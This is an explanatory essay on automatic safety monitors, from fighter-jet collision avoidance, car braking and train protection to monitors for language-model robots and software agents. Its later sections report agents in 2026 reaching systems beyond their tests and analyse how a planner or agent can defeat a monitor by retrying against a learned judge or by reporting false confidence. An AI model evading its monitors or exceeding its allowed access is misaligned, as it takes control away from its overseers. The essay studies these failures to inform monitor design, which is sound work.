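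The reported number of F-16s saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (AGCAS) has hardly changed for years. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already listed 12, along with three F-22s. Either the system has had no confirmed F-16 rescue since then, or the public count is out of date.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three F-22 cases:

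- In December 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico. The system sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, and he or she recovered without an automatic pull-up, at 1,430 feet.
- In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled the aircraft past vertical and dived at about 600 mph. The system recovered it about 2,600 feet above the ground.
- In March 2021, a pilot searching for another aircraft dived towards the Pacific at about 800 mph. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

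The Air Force Safety Center counts all three, while Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaskan one. The F-22's version triggers at a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain, so it may intervene while the pilot still has time to recover. Lockheed Martin lacked the data to run its usual analysis, and its count follows a separate Defense Department review of mishap reports and pilot interviews.

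A pilot who was unconscious when Auto GCAS pulled up might still have survived without it. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in an F-16V that did not have the system, and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. According to NOWnews, he woke after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely. If Auto GCAS had pulled the aircraft up before he woke, the flight would probably have been counted as a rescue.

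NOWnews reports that Taiwan lost F-16 pilots to blackouts in 2020 and 2022. An F-16V also crashed into the sea in January 2026, although Huang cautions against blaming that crash on the lack of an automatic ground collision avoidance system. Taiwan's older aircraft have analogue flight controls, so engineers first had to adapt them. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software for testing in July 2026, after Taiwan had asked it to speed up the work.

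The individual cases are still convincing evidence that the system can prevent crashes in real service. An aircraft diving at more than 600 knots with an unconscious pilot has only seconds left, and flight data show when the recovery began. But these cases don't show what share of crashes the system prevents, because the count omits those where it failed to act or acted too late.

A better test would compare ground collisions per flying hour in aircraft with and without Auto GCAS. In 2022, about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system, according to Popular Science, and the rest could have served as a comparison group. But the two groups would have to fly similar missions with similarly experienced pilots, and a few crashes either way could change the result. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from ground collisions is therefore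 an engineering estimate.

### Automatic emergency braking

Crashes between cars are common enough to allow a controlled estimate of how well a safety system prevents them. Automatic emergency braking warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a joint project of car makers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published a study of 98 million vehicles. Cars with the system had 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for 2015 to 2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023 models.

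Researchers cannot count the crashes that automatic braking prevented, so they compare cars that have the system with cars that don't. They also need to allow for how much each group drives. One common method estimates this from crashes that automatic braking should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit 1,000 vehicles and are themselves hit from behind 1,000 times. If cars with the system are also hit from behind 1,000 times but hit only 500 vehicles, the estimated reduction is 50 per cent.

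This method can exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind. Jessica Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found signs of this in a 2017 study that measured exposure by insured years instead. Cars with warning and automatic braking hit other vehicles 50 per cent less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20 per cent more often. With such an increase, a true reduction of 40 per cent would look like 50 per cent, because 1,000 crashes of each kind would become 600 and 1,200.

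The comparison group consisted of the same models without the optional system. This controls for differences between models but not between buyers, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully. A randomised trial would control for both. Still, several studies using different methods have found large reductions, so buyers' habits are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

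The benefit also depends on the type of crash and the lighting. The 2025 study found only a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. In 2022, the Insurance Institute reported 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian detection, but no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. An average across all conditions would therefore overstate the system's benefit on dark roads.

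### False braking and the US rule

Unnecessary braking is harder to count than crashes, because it usually leaves no police report. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after receiving 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. The number of complaints does not establish how often cars brake unnecessarily, since many drivers never complain and some may misunderstand what happened.

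A 2024 NHTSA rule requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The car must avoid a vehicle in front at speeds of up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule also includes two tests for false activation, one in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and one in which it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test.

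These tests catch two known causes of false alarms, but passing them is weak evidence of how often the brakes will act needlessly over years of driving. The main US car makers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had argued that current technology could not reliably meet the requirements and that cars would brake earlier than drivers behind them expected. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, a forecast that depends partly on how well the improved systems avoid false braking.

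### Train protection

A train cannot steer round an obstacle, and a freight train travelling at 25 m/s and slowing at 0.2 m/s² would need about 1,560 metres to stop. Railways have therefore long used automatic brakes to enforce signals. Positive train control, the US version, calculates the distance the train needs to stop or slow down before the next limit. It warns the driver as the train approaches the point where it must start braking, and applies the brakes if the driver does not act.

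Congress required positive train control in 2008, about a month after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways finished installing it on the required lines, nearly 58,000 miles of route, at the end of 2020. It protects against collisions between trains, excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set points. It does not prevent a car from stopping on a level crossing, or detect most broken rails.

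The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has identified more than 150 accidents since 1969, killing about 300 people, that positive train control, which can stop a train automatically, could have prevented. In one respect, this is stronger evidence than a list of crashes that a system is credited with preventing, because these crashes happened. But investigators still had to judge whether the system would have stopped each train in time, and assume that it would have been working.

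The accidents are also rare. At an average of three a year, a year without one would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time even if the new system had no effect. A low count over a few years would therefore be encouraging, but weaker evidence than the car studies, which cover millions of crashes.

### How false alarms disable a monitor

Suppose a real danger arises once every 10,000 hours and a monitor raises a false alarm once every 100 hours. Even if the monitor never misses a danger, the operator will get 100 false alarms for each real one, so ignoring an alarm would be the right decision more than 99 per cent of the time. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true.

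When an alarm goes off falsely too often, managers may turn it off for everyone. Air traffic controllers at Guam had a system that warned them when an aircraft was dangerously low, but it produced so many false warnings that the US Federal Aviation Administration restricted it to a narrow ring far from the airport. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an unrestricted system would have given controllers about a minute's warning, and listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

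A monitor can be off for ordinary reasons. In September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Staff had isolated the high-speed train's warning system after a fault. The train also had automatic protection that could have stopped it, but the crew had left it off because the driver was not trained to use it. The real problem was that the railway let the train run with neither system working, which a calculation that multiplied their failure rates would have missed.

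Pilots seem to have kept Auto GCAS switched on. Fighter Sweep interviewed a number of F-16 pilots and found none who disliked it. The sample was informal, but it suggests that putting non-interference ahead of collision prevention helped keep the system in use, and a monitor that intervened more readily would have saved fewer pilots if they had disabled it.

### The Uber test-vehicle death

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was roughly 109 metres away. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s², the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 28 metres.

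In March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

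Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless, extreme manoeuvres, so its software suppressed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software checked the danger and the human operator had a chance to react. The car would then brake hard if it could still avoid a crash; otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

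When the software recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time, but braking could still have made the crash less severe. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. If full braking at 7 m/s² had begun instantly, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. Even without the one-second delay, the software could not have braked that hard immediately, because another comfort limit let it increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Under that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

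The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations estimate the lost protection more directly than an average from other crashes does, but they come from the manufacturer and depend on assumptions about how Herzberg would have moved.

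The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision contributed. In effect, Uber had replaced an automatic monitor with a person whose attention it did not adequately check. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on during automated driving.

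### Whether operators should be able to override

The strongest reason to allow an override is that the monitor may be wrong. The pilots of Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX aircraft had to counteract automatic commands based on false readings. An operator may also know something that the monitor's model leaves out, for example that the obstacle ahead is steam. Auto GCAS has a pilot override, and in one of the VISTA tests the pilot disengaged the filter and took control.

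The people a monitor protects may be unable to judge whether it is acting correctly. A disoriented pilot can feel level while the aircraft is banking steeply, so a correct recovery may feel like a malfunction. According to The Aviationist, disorientation is the most common cause of the situations from which the system has rescued pilots. An override is harmless when the pilot is unconscious and cannot use it, but a pilot who is awake and confused could use it to undo a rescue.

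An override also limits what the monitor can guarantee. In the F-16, the pilot is both the primary controller and the person who can override the monitor, so the monitor cannot stop a conscious pilot who is determined to fly into the ground. That is acceptable if the purpose is to help a trusted pilot. If the primary controller is untrusted software, someone else must hold the override, and the software must have no way to operate it.

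An override button that the operator has to hold down cancels one intervention, and protection returns on release, whereas a switch that stays off removes protection until someone remembers to turn it back on, as at Southall. For longer shutdowns, designers can require a second person's approval, set a time limit and lower the vehicle's permitted speed while the monitor is off. They can also record every override, because frequent use may reveal a false-alarm problem before it leads operators to switch the monitor off permanently.

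## Monitors for language-model robots and software agents

A foundation model, such as a language model, is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the cabinet", and output motor commands. Nobody can verify such a network, but the Simplex proof holds for any sequence of commands it outputs.

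A robot arm with known dynamics can use the same kind of barrier-function filter as a car or an aircraft. *VLSA* (2025) describes such a filter for avoiding obstacles. The safety proof assumes that the filter has the correct obstacle positions, but in a cluttered kitchen these come from learned perception. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a filter that tracked objects continuously had over 43 per cent fewer collisions in moving scenes than a method that analysed the scene only once. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while the model generates commands. It reports a collision-avoidance rate of 82.81 per cent on a set of simulated tasks.

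### Harms that the motion rules leave out

A filter that prevents every collision would not stop a robot from handing a knife to a baby. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) distinguishes physical safety, which means avoiding certain physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. Its examples of semantic hazards include giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. *LEASH* (2026) notes that a robot following a collision-free path may still place an electronic device in water.

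In these cases the proof is still valid, but the constraint set is missing a rule. Adding rules one at a time won't complete the set if, as Sinha and colleagues believe, it is infeasible to list every semantic constraint. They also find it extremely hard to define a state that captures both the geometry of a scene and its meaning.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pick up such constraints without being given them. It uses pairs of scenes that require the same movement, one safe and one hazardous, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The pairing matters because a clumsy robot can look safe simply by failing the task. For the same reason, the test records when the robot gets within 10 centimetres of the relevant object and when it reaches a nearly irreversible position, as well as whether it finishes.

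Further training on only safe demonstrations made four models better at the safe tasks, but they also carried out more of the hazardous ones because their motor skills had improved. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm.

Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge, which could replace a hazardous action with a command to hold still, but the robot could still take hazardous actions that the judge missed. Training the robot to refuse worked poorly when the safe and hazardous scenes looked or sounded alike. Engineers can put a learned judge in the monitor, but the trusted base then includes a component that nobody can verify.

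### From checking motion to authorising an action

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, proposes that a monitor should authorise each action before the machine carries it out. It would have to pass seven checks:

- Meaning: the request fits the user's intent and the rules against misuse.
- State: the estimate of the surroundings is reliable enough for this action.
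- Physics: the machine can carry out the action within its limits and without a collision.
- Place: the site's rules allow the action there.
- Time: the action stays safe over the period ahead.
- Fallback: a safe alternative is ready.
- Record: investigators could later reconstruct the decision.

If any check fails, the monitor can change the action, block it, call the fallback or ask a person. Barrier functions handle the physics check, but they do not determine whether the state estimate is reliable or whether the site permits the action.

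In an example from Or, a warehouse robot is told to "move to the target pallet" and proposes to drive at 1.2 m/s. At that speed it needs 0.95 metres to stop: 0.3 metres for a 0.25-second delay, 0.45 metres for braking at 1.6 m/s², and a 0.2-metre margin. Another pallet blocks part of the view, so the robot can reliably confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The instruction is harmless, so a content filter passes it. The motor controller may also accept the command, because an out-of-date map shows a clear aisle. Only the state check would stop the robot, because its stopping distance is longer than the stretch of floor it can confirm is clear.

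The review defines a silent failure as a system authorising an invalid action and carrying on as if nothing were wrong. It counts an action as valid if the same authorisation rules would accept it given the true state of the world. The definition therefore covers mistakes about the state of the world but not gaps in the rules. For example, if no rule forbids handing a knife to a baby, doing so does not count as a silent failure.

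One of the proposed measures also needs correcting. It is meant to give the share of invalid actions in which the monitor intervened, but it counts only changes, blocks and requests for human help, so a robot that always switched to its fallback would score zero.

Or did not build or test the full set of seven checks. Requiring every action to pass all seven would also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly rejected 2 per cent of good actions, independently of the others, together they would reject about 13 per cent.

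### Turning instructions into rules

Several systems do part of this authorisation with rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the construction area" or "enter the storeroom only after passing the scanner". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against these rules. In tests with attacks designed to make the robot misbehave, the share of unsafe plans it carried out fell from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, according to Or. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) puts the lower figure at below 3 per cent.

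That is a large reduction, but the check is exact only for the rules the trusted model wrote. If those rules miss a hazard, the later logic cannot catch it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting foundation models draft rules but not approve them. Other tools would check the drafts for consistency, trace them to the system's requirements and compare them with its observed behaviour.

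*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which uses fixed logic to reject unsafe commands before the language model writes any robot code. For the remaining commands, SafeGate uses the logic solver Z3 to check conditions that must hold during the task, including when to abort.

Rules can also accumulate during operation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a system that reviews completed runs, turns unsafe or inefficient behaviour into new rules, and deletes rules that trigger too often. Deleting them reduces unnecessary blocks, but a rule may trigger often because the danger is common. Air traffic managers at Guam took a similar risk when they restricted their low-altitude warning to reduce unnecessary alerts.

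### Commands that hide their route

A plan checker can apply a correct rule and still miss a violation, because a high-level command leaves out details. Suppose the rule is never to enter a construction area, and the plan is "go to the hall". The plan doesn't mention the construction area, so the checker accepts it. The navigation software then chooses the shortest route, which runs through the construction area.

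*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expands each command into the routes the navigation software might take. It checks every combination of the robot's location, the status of the rule and the current step in the plan. For a map of 100 regions, a rule with two possible statuses and a plan of three steps, it checks at most 800 combinations. It then either certifies that no permitted route breaks the rule or returns a route that does.

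In 12 test cases with a hidden hazard, the ordinary check accepted every plan, and the expanded check rejected them all. The expanded check also gave the right answer in 16 control cases. The team designed the cases to contain this flaw, so the results don't show how common it is. In 14 further cases that used RoboGuard and an existing language-model planner, the expansion exposed two hidden hazards, but five cases produced no verdict because of errors in the action descriptions passed between the programs.

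The program can also look for a safe route. It found one in 72 of 90 tests with a hazard on the shortest route. Deleting the forbidden region from the map gave the same answer in all 90, so the more complicated method is useful mainly for rules that depend on the order of events. The certificate assumes that the map is right and that the list of possible routes is complete. All the tests used stored maps, with no moving robot.

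### Mission-level monitors

A car can drive without risking a collision and still skip a required checkpoint or use too much fuel to finish its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds such requirements to the monitor. The monitor simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects any that would make the car unsafe, take it into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish within its fuel budget. This budget serves the same purpose as the deadline for Phan and colleagues' rover.

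They inserted faulty commands into 108 simulated drives for each design. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions without a monitor and 73 per cent with the new monitor. With a Simplex monitor for driving safety alone, it also completed 44 per cent. The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel.

A more informative comparison used a monitor that had the mission rules but checked only the current state. This monitor detected faults in 41 per cent of drives, yet the car still completed only 44 per cent of its missions, because it usually could not recover once it had broken a mission rule.

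Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 drives that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback had taken over in all 30 but could not prevent the mission from failing, and 24 of the drives involved a driving-safety failure. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down, but does not take it back to a missed checkpoint. The Simplex guarantee depends mainly on a fallback that can keep every rule from any state the monitor accepts, and this monitor therefore lacks one.

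The planner in these tests followed fixed rules. In a smaller trial of 36 drives per design, which also used no language model, a neural network chose the commands, and success rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

### When the controller can try again

A language-model planner may generate ten plans and submit the best, or submit another each time the monitor rejects one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* shows that this can defeat a monitor designed to evaluate one proposal per cycle.

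Suppose every plan the robot proposes is unsafe, and the monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe plan 5 per cent of the time. The robot carries out the first plan that passes. Its chance of acting on an unsafe plan depends on how many it tries and on whether the monitor's errors coincide:

| Plans tried | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
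| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A planner can get past the test by repeatedly trying different plans, even if it is not hostile. To keep the total chance of an error below 5 per cent in the worst case, designers would have to cap the number of tries and make the test stricter, with an error rate per try of 0.5 per cent for ten tries or 0.1 per cent for fifty.

The paper's theorem calls for a different kind of check. Before considering any proposal, the monitor works out a set of acceptable commands, Â, from its own information. Let A(x) be the commands that are safe in the true state x, meaning that they break no rule and leave the fallback able to recover. The probability that designers must limit is

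P(Â contains a command outside A(x))

By the theorem, the worst possible planner has exactly this probability of carrying out an unsafe command in a given cycle, even if it can retry without limit and has perfect information about the true state. The planner's choice doesn't matter if every command in the set is safe, but a sufficiently persistent planner may find an unsafe command if the set contains one.

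The car from the earlier examples can meet this requirement. Suppose its monitor is 95 per cent confident that the wall is at least 48 metres away and that the speed is at most 21 m/s. With a gain of 2, the filter calculates an acceleration limit of 0.4 m/s² for that worst case. If both bounds are correct, every command below the limit is safe, so the chance of error stays at 5 per cent however many commands are tested. Simplex monitors and barrier filters with fixed calculations already work this way. The risk from retrying arises when a learned judge, a random simulation or a statistical test evaluates each proposal separately.

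The guarantee also needs complete mediation, which means that every command must pass through the monitor. The monitor must also not relax its check based on the planner's reports. If it skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence, a faulty planner could avoid every check by always reporting high confidence. The planner can safely suggest removing commands from the set, because removing commands cannot add a dangerous one.

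A second theorem limits what any monitor can do when two situations look alike:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose a robot is about to pour boiling water into a jug that may or may not be heatproof. Here α is the chance that the monitor allows the pour when the jug would crack, β is the chance that it refuses when the jug is heatproof, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two kinds of jug. If the two kinds look identical to the sensors, δ is zero, and a monitor that allows pouring into a heatproof jug 90 per cent of the time must have an α of at least 90 per cent. If δ is 0.2, α is still at least 70 per cent. More computation cannot lower these limits, but the robot can avoid the problem by choosing an action that is safe for both kinds of jug, such as letting the water cool first.

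These results are mathematical, with no experiments. Engineers must also supply the set A(x), which is available for a braking car but not for most of the semantic harms that Sinha and colleagues describe.

### What changes for software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that can, for example, send an email, edit a file or make a payment. A monitor can inspect each call before it runs, much as a filter inspects a motor command. The other requirements for the guarantee are harder to meet for software agents.

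| Ingredient | Car or robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A few measured numbers, such as position and speed | Files, accounts, messages and other people's systems, many of them invisible to the monitor |
| Model | Equations of motion with bounded errors | Exact for some programs, but missing for remote services and people's reactions |
| Safe set | States from which the fallback can keep every rule | Known for some limits and reversible changes, and otherwise usually unknown |
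| Fallback | Braking or holding position | Refusing the call or restoring a saved copy, but nothing that recalls a sent message |
| Actuator interface | A fixed set of motors | Every tool, network connection and password the agent can use |

Fixed rules work well when the harm depends on quantities the monitor controls. Suppose an agent may spend up to £500 a day. The state is the amount already spent, s, and the safe set contains every state where 500 − s is at least zero. The monitor refuses any payment that would take the total over £500. Refusal is a complete fallback because it leaves the total unchanged. The agent gains nothing by repeating a refused request, because the test is exact.

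Even this monitor can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent £300 and requests two payments of £150 at once. Each alone would bring the total to £450, but a monitor that checks both before recording either would let the total reach £600. The monitor must check and record each payment as one indivisible step, which databases can do.

Designers can also create a recoverable state where none existed. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program, leaving the original untouched until the changes pass their tests. A database can group changes into a transaction and undo all of them if one fails. Both keep the original state recoverable, as in Sha's sorting example, where the original list was still available after a bad sort. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives a monitor time to cancel harmful ones, if it can recognise them.

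An agent cannot undo publishing a password or sending a confidential file. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be unsafe. If it halts while moving money between accounts, it may have taken the money from one without adding it to the other. If it has switched off a firewall for maintenance and the monitor stops it before it switches the firewall back on, the network stays exposed. Refusing a call is therefore a safe fallback only if the earlier calls left the system in a safe state.

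The actuator interface is harder to monitor when one tool can do many things. It is easy to check a tool that only sends email to approved addresses. But a tool that runs any command on a computer can send email, delete files or start another program, so the text of a call may reveal little about its effects. In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their tests, which is evidence that the interface their developers guarded did not cover every way the agents could act.

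Many important rules, such as a ban on misleading a customer, have no exact test. A monitor would need a learned judge to enforce them, and an agent could get past the judge by retrying. If the judge missed a bad message 1 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, an agent that kept rewriting the message would get one through within 100 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Stricter rules can also make an agent less useful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a finding that blocking a software agent's unsafe actions can keep it from completing its task.

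### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. In the runtime version, a verified gatekeeper allows an untrusted AI's proposal only if it comes with such a proof.

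The design extends the principle behind certified control. If the proof checker were sound, retries would not defeat the design, because no number of attempts produces a valid proof of a false statement. But the statement is about the world model, which may be incomplete. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something that matters, the total risk could be slightly above 1 per cent.

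In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that nobody can model or measure the most worrying threats, such as biological ones, in enough detail. The framework's defenders can answer that it promises safety relative to a model, which may include uncertainty. This answer works for a battery or a braking car, because engineers can bound the model's errors by measurement. It is much weaker for an agent that deals with people, because nobody has a comparable bound on how they will respond.

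Learning the world model from data would cover more of the world but would add another unverified network to the trusted base. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Similarly, if an AI searches for proposals that a gatekeeper will accept, the accepted proposals would tend to exploit the model's errors, even if those errors are rare.

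Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. No published system yet provides a verified gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent. Work on vehicles and robots has a narrower aim. Zheng and colleagues keep foundation models outside the trusted core and put an ordinary Simplex layer between the learned controller and the machine. The problems they list as unsolved include writing the specifications and making the abstract model match the physical system.
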